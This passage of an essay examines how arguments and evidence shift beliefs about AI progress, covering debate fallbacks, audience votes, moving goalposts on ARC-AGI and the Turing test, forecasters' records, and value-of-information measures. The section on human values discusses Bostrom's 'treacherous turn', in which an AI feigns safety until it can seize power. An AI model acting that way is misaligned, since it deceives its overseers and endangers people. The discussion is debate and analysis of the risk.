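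Under these payoffs, debaters earn nothing for changing only a fallback position. When a believer offers a sceptic "if p, then r", the sceptic rejects the premise and the believer accepts the conclusion. The argument can't refute either one's current position, so the paper puts the strategy of always arguing this way in its "refusenik" group, along with walking out. Two debaters who both follow it never change their minds, so they stay at chance accuracy however long they talk, but only because they receive no information from outside the debate. If the sceptic can later learn p from outside, an argument that changed neither debater's mind determines whether the sceptic ends up accepting r.

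The paper's ideal debating partner works on fallback positions first. This partner would rule out every false position except the one the other person holds, then refute that one, so that the other person moves only once, straight to the truth. None of the model's strategies targets positions this precisely. The approach is also risky if the debate might end early, because the other person would still have all their mistakes.

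A new fallback position isn't necessarily better than the old one. Suppose a sceptic grants in a debate that if AI can do research mathematics, it can replace researchers. If AI turns out to be able to do the mathematics but not replace researchers, that sceptic will wrongly conclude that it can do both, while a more stubborn sceptic who never granted the conditional will be right.

### The same example with probabilities

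Most people don't hold such claims to be simply true or false. Betz, in *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods*, treats arguments as constraints on degrees of belief instead. Someone who fully accepts "if p, then r", for example, can't consistently think r less likely than p. In these terms, the sceptic's fallback is the conditional probability P(r | p), which is how likely they think r would be if p were true. With invented numbers, the debate might have this effect:

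| The sceptic's probability | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| p | 5% | 5% |
| r if p is true | 20% | 80% |
| r if p is false | 2% | 2% |
| r overall | 2.9% | 5.9% |

Belief in r has risen from about 3% to about 6%, a change few surveys would detect. If p then happens, the sceptic will give r a probability of 80% instead of 20%.

The sceptic could also accept the argument by becoming surer that p is false. Suppose they start from the same numbers, rule out p without r, and keep the relative probabilities of the remaining combinations the same. Their belief in r stays at about 3%, while their belief in p falls from 5% to 1%. Someone who polled them that evening would conclude that the debate had made them more sceptical. But if p happened and they still accepted the argument, they would have to accept r completely.

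Asking people "What would you say about r if p happened?" before and after the debate would reveal the change in both cases. Tetlock asked his experts for conditional probabilities of this kind. Asking about a later date can also reveal agreement that a yes-or-no question would miss, and some sceptics of AI risk give much higher estimates over longer horizons.

### Taking the argument back

In the model, a debater can't withdraw an argument once they have accepted it, but a real sceptic can. We can allow for this by treating "p implies r" as a fourth claim, which the sceptic accepts at first. Once they accept p, they can keep this claim and accept r, or drop it and go on denying r. Either way, they change their opinion about p and one other claim, so the rule of fewest changes no longer favours accepting r, and the model would select one of the two options at random.

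Whether the sceptic drops the argument may depend on what else they believe because of it. If they have used the difficulty of mathematics to explain several of AI's failures, dropping the argument means revising those explanations too. Dropping it can also be reasonable, because someone who was 95% sure that AI couldn't do research mathematics has just learned that they misjudged mathematics, and may well doubt their other beliefs about what it requires.

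Kopecky defends the rule itself by saying that the latest argument shouldn't have a disproportionate influence, because earlier arguments led a person to their old position and later ones will constrain their beliefs further. That is sensible, but counting opinions doesn't account for how much each one matters. Most sceptics would find it much harder to give up s, on which they may have based a career or a pension, than to give up p.

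Some people will have agreed to the argument without seeing what followed from it. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) points out that people often find it easier to say which sentences they accept than which arguments, and that it can be hard to work out what an argument commits them to. A sceptic's agreement during a debate is therefore weak evidence that their fallback position has changed. It would be better to ask them what they would conclude if p happened.

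They may also forget the argument. The nearest experimental parallel is probably research on inoculation, in which people read a warning meant to change how they react to misinformation later. In one study in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, participants read such a warning about climate change and then saw a misleading petition immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. The researchers expected the protection to last 10 days but not 30, unless people had a reminder in between. As the title indicates, boosters aimed at memory made it last longer. Years may pass between an argument about AI and the event that makes it matter, without any reminders.

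### What audience votes can't show

On June 22, 2023, four AI researchers debated before a sold-out hall in Toronto whether AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning roughly a threat to humanity's survival. As Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) recounts, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The audience voted before and after:

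| Vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After, as first reported | 61% | 39% |
| After, final count | 64% | 36% |

These figures come from *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) and a reader's comment there that gives the final count. At the start, 92% of the audience said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and it isn't clear how many people replied. A three-point difference could easily come from who chose to respond.

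Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3% swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, although nearly two thirds of the final votes went against them. A separate Munk Debates notice (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing doesn't show how many people did. Even if exactly the same people voted both times, the share who changed their vote could be anything from 3%, if every switch was to no, to 69%, if 36% switched to no and 33% to yes.

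The vote also grouped together people with different fallbacks. According to von Wendt's summary, which openly favours Tegmark and Bengio, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible but that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it would not arrive in the foreseeable future. If superhuman AI appeared, people who had voted no for Mitchell's reason would have to reconsider, but those who had voted no for LeCun's reason would not. A listener who arrived agreeing with Mitchell could have left with LeCun's argument as a fallback. They would have voted no both times, but the debate would have made them harder to persuade later.

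Other audiences have moved further. Open to Debate's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022), an analysis by the political scientist Lee Drutman, found that across 119 debates the winning side's share of decided votes rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The series declared whichever side gained more the winner, so this average would be above zero even if votes had changed at random, but 10 points is still a lot. Open to Debate notes that people changed their minds more on science and technology than on politics and economics. The audiences had chosen to attend, so they may have been unusually open to persuasion, and their votes show only what they thought that evening.

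### Evidence from persuasion research

Psychologists have looked for messages that change a related opinion but not the one they are about. Glaser, Dickel and colleagues (2015) call this displacement in *Lateral attitude change*. It would show that an argument can affect what someone thinks without changing the view it targets. It differs from a shifted fallback because the related opinion changes immediately rather than after a later event.

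Researchers have found it hard to produce this effect deliberately. *Lateral attitude change* (Linne, Glaser and colleagues, 2020) describes three experiments in which 471 people in total read product ratings. The researchers told some of them not to trust the ratings, hoping that they would keep their opinion of the rated product but change their opinion of similar ones. Opinions of the rated product still changed, and the effect on similar products was weaker. Product ratings are very different from arguments about AI, but these results are a reason not to assume that hidden effects are common.

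An argument can also make people more or less certain of their view without changing their vote. *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* reports that people became more certain of their opinion after resisting an attack that they believed was strong. But people who feel they defended their opinion badly sometimes become less certain of it and easier to persuade next time.

The best-known form of delayed persuasion is the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* explains that people may dismiss a message because of a warning about it, then find the message more convincing over time as they forget that the warning applied to it. Unlike the sleeper effect, a shifted fallback depends on remembering. Persuasion also doesn't usually grow with time. For example, the meta-analysis *When guilt works* found that appeals to guilt had weaker effects after a delay.

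No study therefore seems to have tested directly whether an argument can shift people's fallbacks while leaving their stated view unchanged. Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could give the argument "if p, then r" to a random half of a group of sceptics, ask everyone how likely r is and how likely it would be if p happened, and then ask about r again after p happens. If the argument had changed the fallback, the two halves would give similar answers about r at first and different ones after p. If they differed only on the hypothetical question, the argument would have changed how people expected to respond to p, but not how they actually responded. Some participants should skip the hypothetical question, since answering it may commit people to a fallback position.

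### Retreat and motte-and-bailey

When someone retreats to a weaker claim, opponents sometimes accuse them of a motte-and-bailey. In this manoeuvre, the arguer asserts a bold claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim after the challenger has gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it in 2005 after a type of medieval castle. People lived and worked in the castle's pleasant but exposed courtyard, the bailey, and fled to a cramped, well-defended tower, the motte, when enemies came.

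For instance, a sceptic says that AI can't do research mathematics. When shown a proof produced by an AI, they say they only meant that AI doesn't understand mathematics as people do. A month later they tell another audience that AI can't do research mathematics. A believer can do the same by predicting that AI will replace researchers next year, defending only the claim that it will help them when challenged, and then repeating the original prediction.

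The manoeuvre looks just like an honest retreat until the sceptic returns to the old position. It is impossible in the model, where nobody can return to a position that an argument has ruled out. A sceptic who moves from 000 to 100 and stays there has conceded p, even if they never admit that they were wrong. But if they are back at 000 the following month, with no new reason to doubt the proof, they have conceded nothing. They need not be dishonest, since they may remember their old opinion better than the evidence that refuted it. Reminding them of the proof is a fair first test, because someone who had merely forgotten it should concede p again and stop asserting the bold claim.

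Critics can also mistake two people's separate claims for a motte-and-bailey. If Mitchell denies that superhuman AI is near and LeCun then says that people could control it anyway, their side has made a bold claim and a safer one, but neither of them has retreated. The accusation is right only if the same person makes both claims and then goes back to the bold one.

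## When is it legitimate to change the test for AI?

AI researchers have long complained that people stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it, which they call the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler stated it as a rule that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that rule AI could never pass a test of intelligence, and anyone who followed it would always be moving the goalposts. But people sometimes drop a test because they learned from the result that it was a bad one.

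### Chess and construct validity

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. People who then said that chess didn't need general intelligence were right to change the test, because Deep Blue had won without it.

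Chess had poor construct validity as a test of machine intelligence, the same fault that Narayanan and Kapoor find in AI benchmarks. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so testers use a proxy. Chess may be a passable one in people, who can't play it well without learning, planning and remembering. But that link depends on how human minds work, and Deep Blue's engineers built a machine that played well by other methods.

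How a machine passes a test can greatly affect how much the pass should change someone's mind. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives a new machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. They think it would pass a certain test 90% of the time if it were, and 5% of the time if it weren't. A pass should raise their 10% to 67%. Now suppose they learn that the machine relied on brute-force search, which would let a machine without general intelligence pass 60% of the time. If the 90% stays the same, the pass should raise their 10% only to 14%. The pass is still some evidence of general intelligence, unless a machine without it would have passed just as often.

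Passing a test by an unexpected method doesn't by itself discredit the test. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The sceptic also has to show that the method doesn't produce the other abilities the test was meant to indicate. This was easy with Deep Blue, because anyone could see that it had no other abilities. Language models have many, and nobody fully understands how they work, so the objection that "it is only matching patterns" is a guess about the method and deserves less weight.

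### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21% of the time. A test on which ELIZA can match GPT-4o is probably not measuring intelligence. Jones and Bergen describe it as a test of how humanlike a machine seems.

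Some philosophers had rejected the test decades earlier. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that simply looks up a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. Block wrote that it would pass with "the intelligence of a toaster". Someone who agreed with Block at the time can dismiss the 2025 result without moving the goalposts, but the same dismissal is harder to defend from someone who first discovered the objection in 2025.

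These cases suggest four questions to ask when a person changes the test:

- Had they publicly accepted the old test as sufficient? Hofstadter had, for chess, so he had something to take back. The question applies to individuals, because if one sceptic proposes a test and another rejects it, neither has moved.
- Did they name its fault before the result? Block did.
- Can AI pass the new test in a way that they would have to admit? In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the machine must say what is too big. Language models could do this with over 90% accuracy by 2019, and in 2022 several researchers who had promoted the test published a paper about its "defeat".
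- Did their confidence fall? If they had thought a pass unlikely without real intelligence, it should have fallen at least a little.

The same questions apply to someone who predicted fast progress and was wrong. Lakatos's demand for novel predictions resembles the question about the new test, but a person can meet that demand without admitting that the old result counted.

### ARC-AGI through three versions

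François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, not how much it already knows. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. The latest scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and most of the stated purposes come from TBPN Digest (2025).

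| Version | Stated purpose | Early AI result | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | To challenge deep learning, the method behind modern AI | Unsolved for five years | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | To require longer reasoning and resist brute force | 16% in July 2025 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | To test exploring, learning and planning in unfamiliar games | 0.26% at launch in March | 100% |

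OpenAI's o3 beat the first version in December 2024, at a cost that TBPN Digest (2026) puts at roughly $2,000 per task. Chollet called the result a breakthrough but said that o3 wasn't AGI (artificial general intelligence), since it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected the second version to be much harder for o3, which later scored about 3% on it. He said he would stop making new tests when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In his view, AGI will have arrived at that point.

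By that rule, releasing another version is a legitimate new attempt to find such tasks, and it could fail. ARC Prize also began preparing replacements before the existing versions were beaten. It previewed games from the third version in July 2025, when the best score on the second was 16%. OnPageNews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) reported in April that ARC Prize was recruiting for a fourth. But the first version lasted about five years, the second a little over one, and the third less than six months. Anyone who accepts Chollet's rule should take that trend as evidence that AGI is closer.

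Chollet's earlier statements about the third version are harder to judge. Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet had long thought large language models were a dead end for AGI. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In spring 2026 he told Fast Company that rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. But he also told the magazine that AI companies had raised their scores on the second version by "preemptive brute forcing", or trying to guess every possible task in advance, and that he expected them to do the same on the third. He hadn't said how to tell whether a rapid rise in scores came from real progress or from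 brute force.

A member of the forum where that interview was quoted, in a thread called *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, predicted that models would score high, believers would announce AGI, and cynics would scoff. The member also expected Chollet to say that the companies had gamed the test and to release a fourth version.

The prediction was right about the scores but wrong about how Chollet's side would respond. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before publication, doesn't mention gaming the test. It calls the model a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization, though not AGI. ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it had never accepted the test as sufficient. ARC Prize also admitted it had been wrong to expect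 AI to need more moves than people even in games it could solve. Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96% of levels.

One claim did shift. At launch, according to TBPN Digest's summary, Knoop thought that AI beating the third version would probably signal that agents could work effectively in open-ended, unfamiliar settings. After AI beat it, ARC Prize stressed that the games have closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. That was already true in March. Knoop hedged his claim, and the summary may not have kept his exact wording, but anyone who relied on it should ask why beating the test no longer counts as that signal.

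The test's conditions are also open to dispute. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Decoder reported that in August, before Astra's result, Chollet had accepted general-purpose settings like those behind the 99.9% score, as long as all customers could use them and companies reported the cost. A sceptic who now counts only the standard score would be rejecting a kind of setup that Chollet had already accepted. Some conditions seem to have loosened in AI's favour. TBPN Digest described a $10,000 limit on the cost of each official run, but every published Astra run cost more than $17,000.

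Believers in AGI also moved the goalposts. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's launch. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and EconoTimes (2026) points out that Astra's scores leave open whether it meets that definition. Brockman spoke of an era, not a finished system. Still, treating a puzzle score as the arrival of AGI is the reverse of the AI effect, because it replaces a hard test with an easier one.

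### Two sceptics' records

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, is one of the most widely cited critics of the AI industry. The programmer Dan Luu checked his forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. He said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million. He also argued in 2024 that AI models could not get much better, because their error rate had stopped falling.

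Luu got the list of predictions from ChatGPT and then read the posts it linked to, so the list isn't a random sample, and Luu's contempt for Zitron is plain. But Luu left out one prediction that other critics had scored as wrong. They said Zitron had predicted OpenAI's collapse, but he had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu excluded this prediction because it was almost bound to come true.

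How Zitron changed his forecasting matters more here than how many forecasts he missed. In one post he wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that he would instead describe what the bursting of the AI bubble would consist of. Replacing a date with a list of observable events can improve a forecast, but without a deadline the forecaster can always say the events are still to come. Luu found that Zitron made fewer dated claims afterwards. His confidence does not seem to have fallen much either. In January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year earlier, although by mid-2026 he admitted limited improvement.

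The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has done better. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, published ten tasks and bet on whether AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027. The tasks include understanding a new film or novel, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus also predicted that no system would do more than four by the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor scored that prediction as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, and thought AI could perhaps do one.

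After Astra's success, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model was impressive but no proof of AGI, and pointed back to the same ten tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them. He kept a test that he had published in advance and that could prove him wrong. The computer-checked proofs of late 2026 make the mathematical task look within reach, though the bet concerns arbitrary proofs from the literature, not a few famous ones.

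The bet is weaker evidence of Marcus's confidence than it seems. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage would give $20,000 if he lost. At those odds, the bet favours Marcus if he thinks there is even a 10% chance that AI will do fewer than eight of the tasks, while Brundage needs to be more than 91% sure that it will do at least eight. If AI does eight, Marcus could fairly say that he had never claimed this was unlikely.

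Marcus also called Astra "extraordinarily vindicating", because it writes compact symbolic descriptions of the games it plays, and he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He may be right, but a general-purpose model that learned to write such descriptions also fits the view that training would produce whatever symbols AI needed. Deciding between the two views would take a forecast that only one side had made. In the same post Marcus complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works, which makes the question hard to answer.

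### Forecasts of fast progress that slipped

Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 she could score had overestimated AI. She adds that her sample leans toward people who expect impressive progress, because they are more likely to make notable short-term predictions.

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025, a forecast Taylor marks as mostly false. During 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, "may" come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He was right to become less confident in 2025 as the year passed, but he moved all the lost probability to 2026 instead of spreading it over later years. By early December AI had surpassed the best people in parts of mathematics but had only drawn level with them in forecasting, so the new date also looks wrong.

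The forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a more complicated case. In March 2025 he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code, or what counted as code. Here is how the forecast fared on four readings:

| Reading of "90% of the code" | Share written by AI in autumn 2025 |
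|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | about 40%, and 20–25% of code in finished products |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | about 50% |
| The same, on Anthropic's most automated teams | about 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | closer to 90% than to 50% |

The worldwide figures are an estimate by Anthropic's chatbot, which gave the company's forecast an F when The Information asked it for a grade. The other rows come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which relied partly on private conversations. In October Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly.

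Redwood Research judged Amodei's forecast false on the most natural reading and interpreted him as about 65% confident that it would come true within six months. Someone who had given it a 25% chance would have gained a modest likelihood ratio over Amodei of 0.75 / 0.35, or about 2.1. Redwood Research was more worried that the forecast had not been retracted than that it had been wrong.

The share of code written by AI kept rising, though. In January 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In May AI wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which calls that figure conservative and explains that the company's leaders had included scripts and experimental code when they gave figures of 90% or more. So Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the date, by an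 amount that depends on a definition of which code counts that Anthropic published more than a year after the forecast.

Amodei defended his forecast in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. In the original interview he had said that programmers would still have to specify what to build, so he had set this limit before the result was known. He also said the prediction had come true "at least at some places", but the original forecast was not restricted to some places.

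Amodei also called the share of code "a very weak criterion". Patel had just made a similar point, that compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) already write all of the final software but haven't replaced anyone. Redwood Research had guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would work less than twice as fast. Sceptics and believers can therefore agree to drop this test. But a believer can't cite the 90% as a success and then call the measure unimportant when someone disputes it.

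Amodei replaced it with a series of progressively harder tests: AI writes all the code, then does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%. Publishing the harder tests in advance makes it more difficult to pass off an easy one as a hard one. The dates are less settled. In January he had said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all software engineering from start to finish, and he told Patel one or two years.

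Anthropic forecast in March 2025 that "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research proposed treating this forecast as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6% chance of being right and asked the forecast's supporters to admit it if they turned out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project set an example by reporting that progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in "AI 2027", its own forecast.

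### Did the argument about human values change?

Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether the test has changed. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make people more hopeful about alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. He said earlier writers had worried that nobody could specify human values precisely enough for a machine to use. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, so he thought that part of the problem looked much easier than they had expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them.

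Both sides can find support for their version in the best-known book on the subject, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that programmers would struggle to define a goal such as happiness in code, which supports Barnett. He also wrote that an AI might fully understand that its makers meant something else and still pursue the goal in its code, which supports the reply.

Suppose that in 2014 one person saw a 50% chance that nobody would solve specification and a 60% chance that nobody would solve caring. If the two are independent and either is enough to cause failure, this person should have put the chance of failure at 80%. If language models have solved specification, the estimate should now be 60%. Someone who worried only about caring would have been at 60% all along and has no reason to change. The two people now hold the same opinion for the same reason, so only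 what they said in 2014 can show which of them needed to update.

Barnett later made a stronger claim, that language models follow instructions as well as understand them. A critic answered that this was expected too, because Bostrom had described a "treacherous turn", in which AI systems seem safer as they get smarter until they are capable enough to seize power. Barnett replied that a treacherous turn would explain away the evidence only if today's models were pretending, and they didn't appear to be. The critic pointed out that Bostrom had also allowed for an AI that honestly tries to please its makers until it becomes clever enough to find a disastrous way of doing so.

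Bostrom described these possibilities in print eight years before ChatGPT, so the critic didn't invent them to save the argument. But if a theory predicts good behaviour right up to a catastrophe, good behaviour doesn't support the theory and is only weak evidence against it. The critic also said that existing models barely pursued goals of their own and so weren't the kind of system the warnings were about. Barnett objected that people could say this about any AI that turned out to be safe.

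The critic had, however, become more hopeful about the technical problem, partly because of language models, but still put the chance of catastrophe above 50%. Barnett didn't think alignment was solved, but he wanted people to make a significant update, and much of the argument was over how large it should be. He predicted that over the next few years models would get much better at pursuing goals while remaining about as easy to correct and shut down. The critic thought current methods would probably fail on such systems, but suspected that the two of them would expect the same events until it was too late to act.

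## How can we measure whether a question separates two views?

Barnett and the critic could have checked that suspicion with arithmetic. For any nearer question they considered, each would write down four probabilities: that the main question will resolve yes, that the nearer one will resolve yes, and their revised probabilities for the main question after a yes and after a no on the nearer one. The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures to estimate from these numbers how useful the nearer question is. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person should expect to learn about the main question from the answer. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer the answer should bring two people's views on the main question.

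### Value of information

Dai and colleagues define VOI as an expected fall in uncertainty:

VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Here p is the person's present probability for the main question and q is their probability that the nearer question will resolve yes. After a yes they would move from p to p₁, and after a no to p₀. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

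Entropy measures how unsure a person is. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 1 bit, and falls to 0.97 bits at 60%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0 at certainty. The value of information (VOI) is a person's current uncertainty minus the uncertainty they expect to have after learning the answer.

The four numbers must satisfy p = q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀, because a person's present opinion should match their best estimate of their later one. Someone at 60% who says a yes would take them to 85% and a no would leave them at 60% has made a mistake somewhere.

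A question has the highest possible VOI, H(p), if its answer would completely settle the main question. This maximum is lower for a confident person than for an uncertain one, which makes their scores hard to compare. McCaslin and colleagues imagine someone who gives human extinction from AI a chance of one in a million. To be consistent, this person must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 0.1%. Measured in bits, every question will have almost no value to them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also divide VOI by H(p), which gives the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

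### Why a high likelihood ratio is not enough

VOI puts a number on what a likelihood ratio leaves out. Here are the three invented questions from the start, for the undecided person at even odds between fast progress (F) and slow progress (S):

| Question | Probability on F | Probability on S | Likelihood ratio of a yes | VOI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saturates a benchmark | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.004 |
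| AI doubles a laboratory's research speed | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.15 |
| A very rare event | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.005 |

The rare event has by far the highest ratio, but the undecided person should expect to learn about as little from it as from the benchmark. They should expect to learn about thirty times as much from the research-speed question, even though its ratio is much lower.

People seem to be drawn to questions like the last one. When McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts about what would change their minds, they asked for events with at least a 10% chance, but interviewees still tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, likelier ones. The interviewers admit that they should have asked how probable each event was, as well as how much it would change the person's mind. A rare event may still be worth writing down, because doing so takes little effort and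 the event would nearly settle the dispute, but the two people shouldn't wait for it to end their argument.

### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person at a time. For VOD, let a and b be the present probabilities that A and B give to the main question, with the subscripts 1 and 0 again marking their probabilities after a yes and after a no. The measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use is

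VOD = D(a, b) − r D(a₁, b₁) − (1 − r) D(a₀, b₀)

where D is the size of a disagreement:

D(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)) + y log(y/x) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − x))

D is based on the log score, which rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The first two terms are how much B would expect to gain in log score by adopting A's probability if A is right, and the last two are how much A would expect to gain by adopting B's if B is right. D simplifies to (x − y) times the difference between the logarithms of their odds, so it is zero when A and B agree and grows quickly when one of them is nearly certain.

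A and B may also disagree about q, and r is a compromise between their two figures. It comes from the geometric mean of their odds:

r / (1 − r) = √[ q_A / (1 − q_A) × q_B / (1 − q_B) ]

If A gives yes a probability of 50% and B gives it 10%, their odds are 1 and 1/9. The geometric mean of these odds is 1/3, which converts to a probability of 25%, so r is 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux, because the two people should expect to disagree less once it resolves. They call a question with a negative VOD a divergent crux.

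### Two questions compared

Suppose the main question is whether AI will outperform the best human researchers by 2032. A gives this 60% and B gives it 10%, a gap of 50 percentage points. They consider a benchmark question and a question about whether AI will double one laboratory's research speed. The numbers are invented. They differ from the earlier ones because A and B now disagree about how likely each event is under each view.

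| | Benchmark | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| A's probability of a yes | 90% | 50% |
| B's probability of a yes | 90% | 10% |
| A after a yes / after a no | 61% / 51% | 85% / 35% |
| B after a yes / after a no | 10.5% / 5.5% | 55% / 5% |
| Gap after a yes / after a no | 50.5 / 45.5 points | 30 / 30 points |
| Expected gap | 50 points | 30 points |
| VOI for A | 0.003 bits | 0.20 bits |
| VOI for B | 0.002 bits | 0.11 bits |
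| VOD | −0.01 bits | 0.96 bits |

For A and research speed, for example, VOI is 0.971 − 0.5 × 0.610 − 0.5 × 0.934, or about 0.20. The benchmark question is nearly useless on every measure. The research-speed question would remove about a fifth of A's uncertainty and about a quarter of B's, and either answer would cut the gap between them to 30 points. Their disagreement is now 1.88 bits, so a VOD of 0.96 means they should expect the answer to remove about half of it.

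A and B would both welcome the research-speed question, because each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average and the other's to move 20 points closer. A thinks yes and no are equally likely, so A expects B to end up at 30% on average, halfway between 55% and 5%. B thinks no is much more likely and expects A to end up at 40% on average. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much each side expects the other to learn from the answer. They suggest that a large difference between this and what the other side expects to learn is an opportunity for a bet. Here, A expects B to learn 0.46 bits, but B expects to learn only 0.11.

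### Informative to both, but no closer

Two people can both learn a lot from the answer to a question and still be, on average, as far apart as before. Suppose A and B each think there is a 50% chance that the world's supply of AI chips will double within two years. If it does, A would go from 60% to 80% and B from 10% to 18%. If it doesn't, A would fall to 40% and B to 2%. This question has a VOI of 0.12 bits for A and 0.06 for B, far more than the benchmark. But the gap between them would be 62 points after a yes and 38 after a no, which averages to the 50 points they started with, because they agree on how likely the doubling is.

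The same thing happens whenever two people agree on how likely a yes is. Each person's later probabilities must average out to their present one, so if both use the same q, the average gap between them stays the same, or grows if one answer would make them swap sides. VOD is even lower for such questions, because a disagreement counts as larger when one person is close to certainty. In the chip example, it is −0.38 bits. So we can expect a question to narrow the gap only if the two people disagree about the answer beforehand. That disagreement isn't enough by itself, since people can disagree about who will win the next election without the result affecting either one's timeline.

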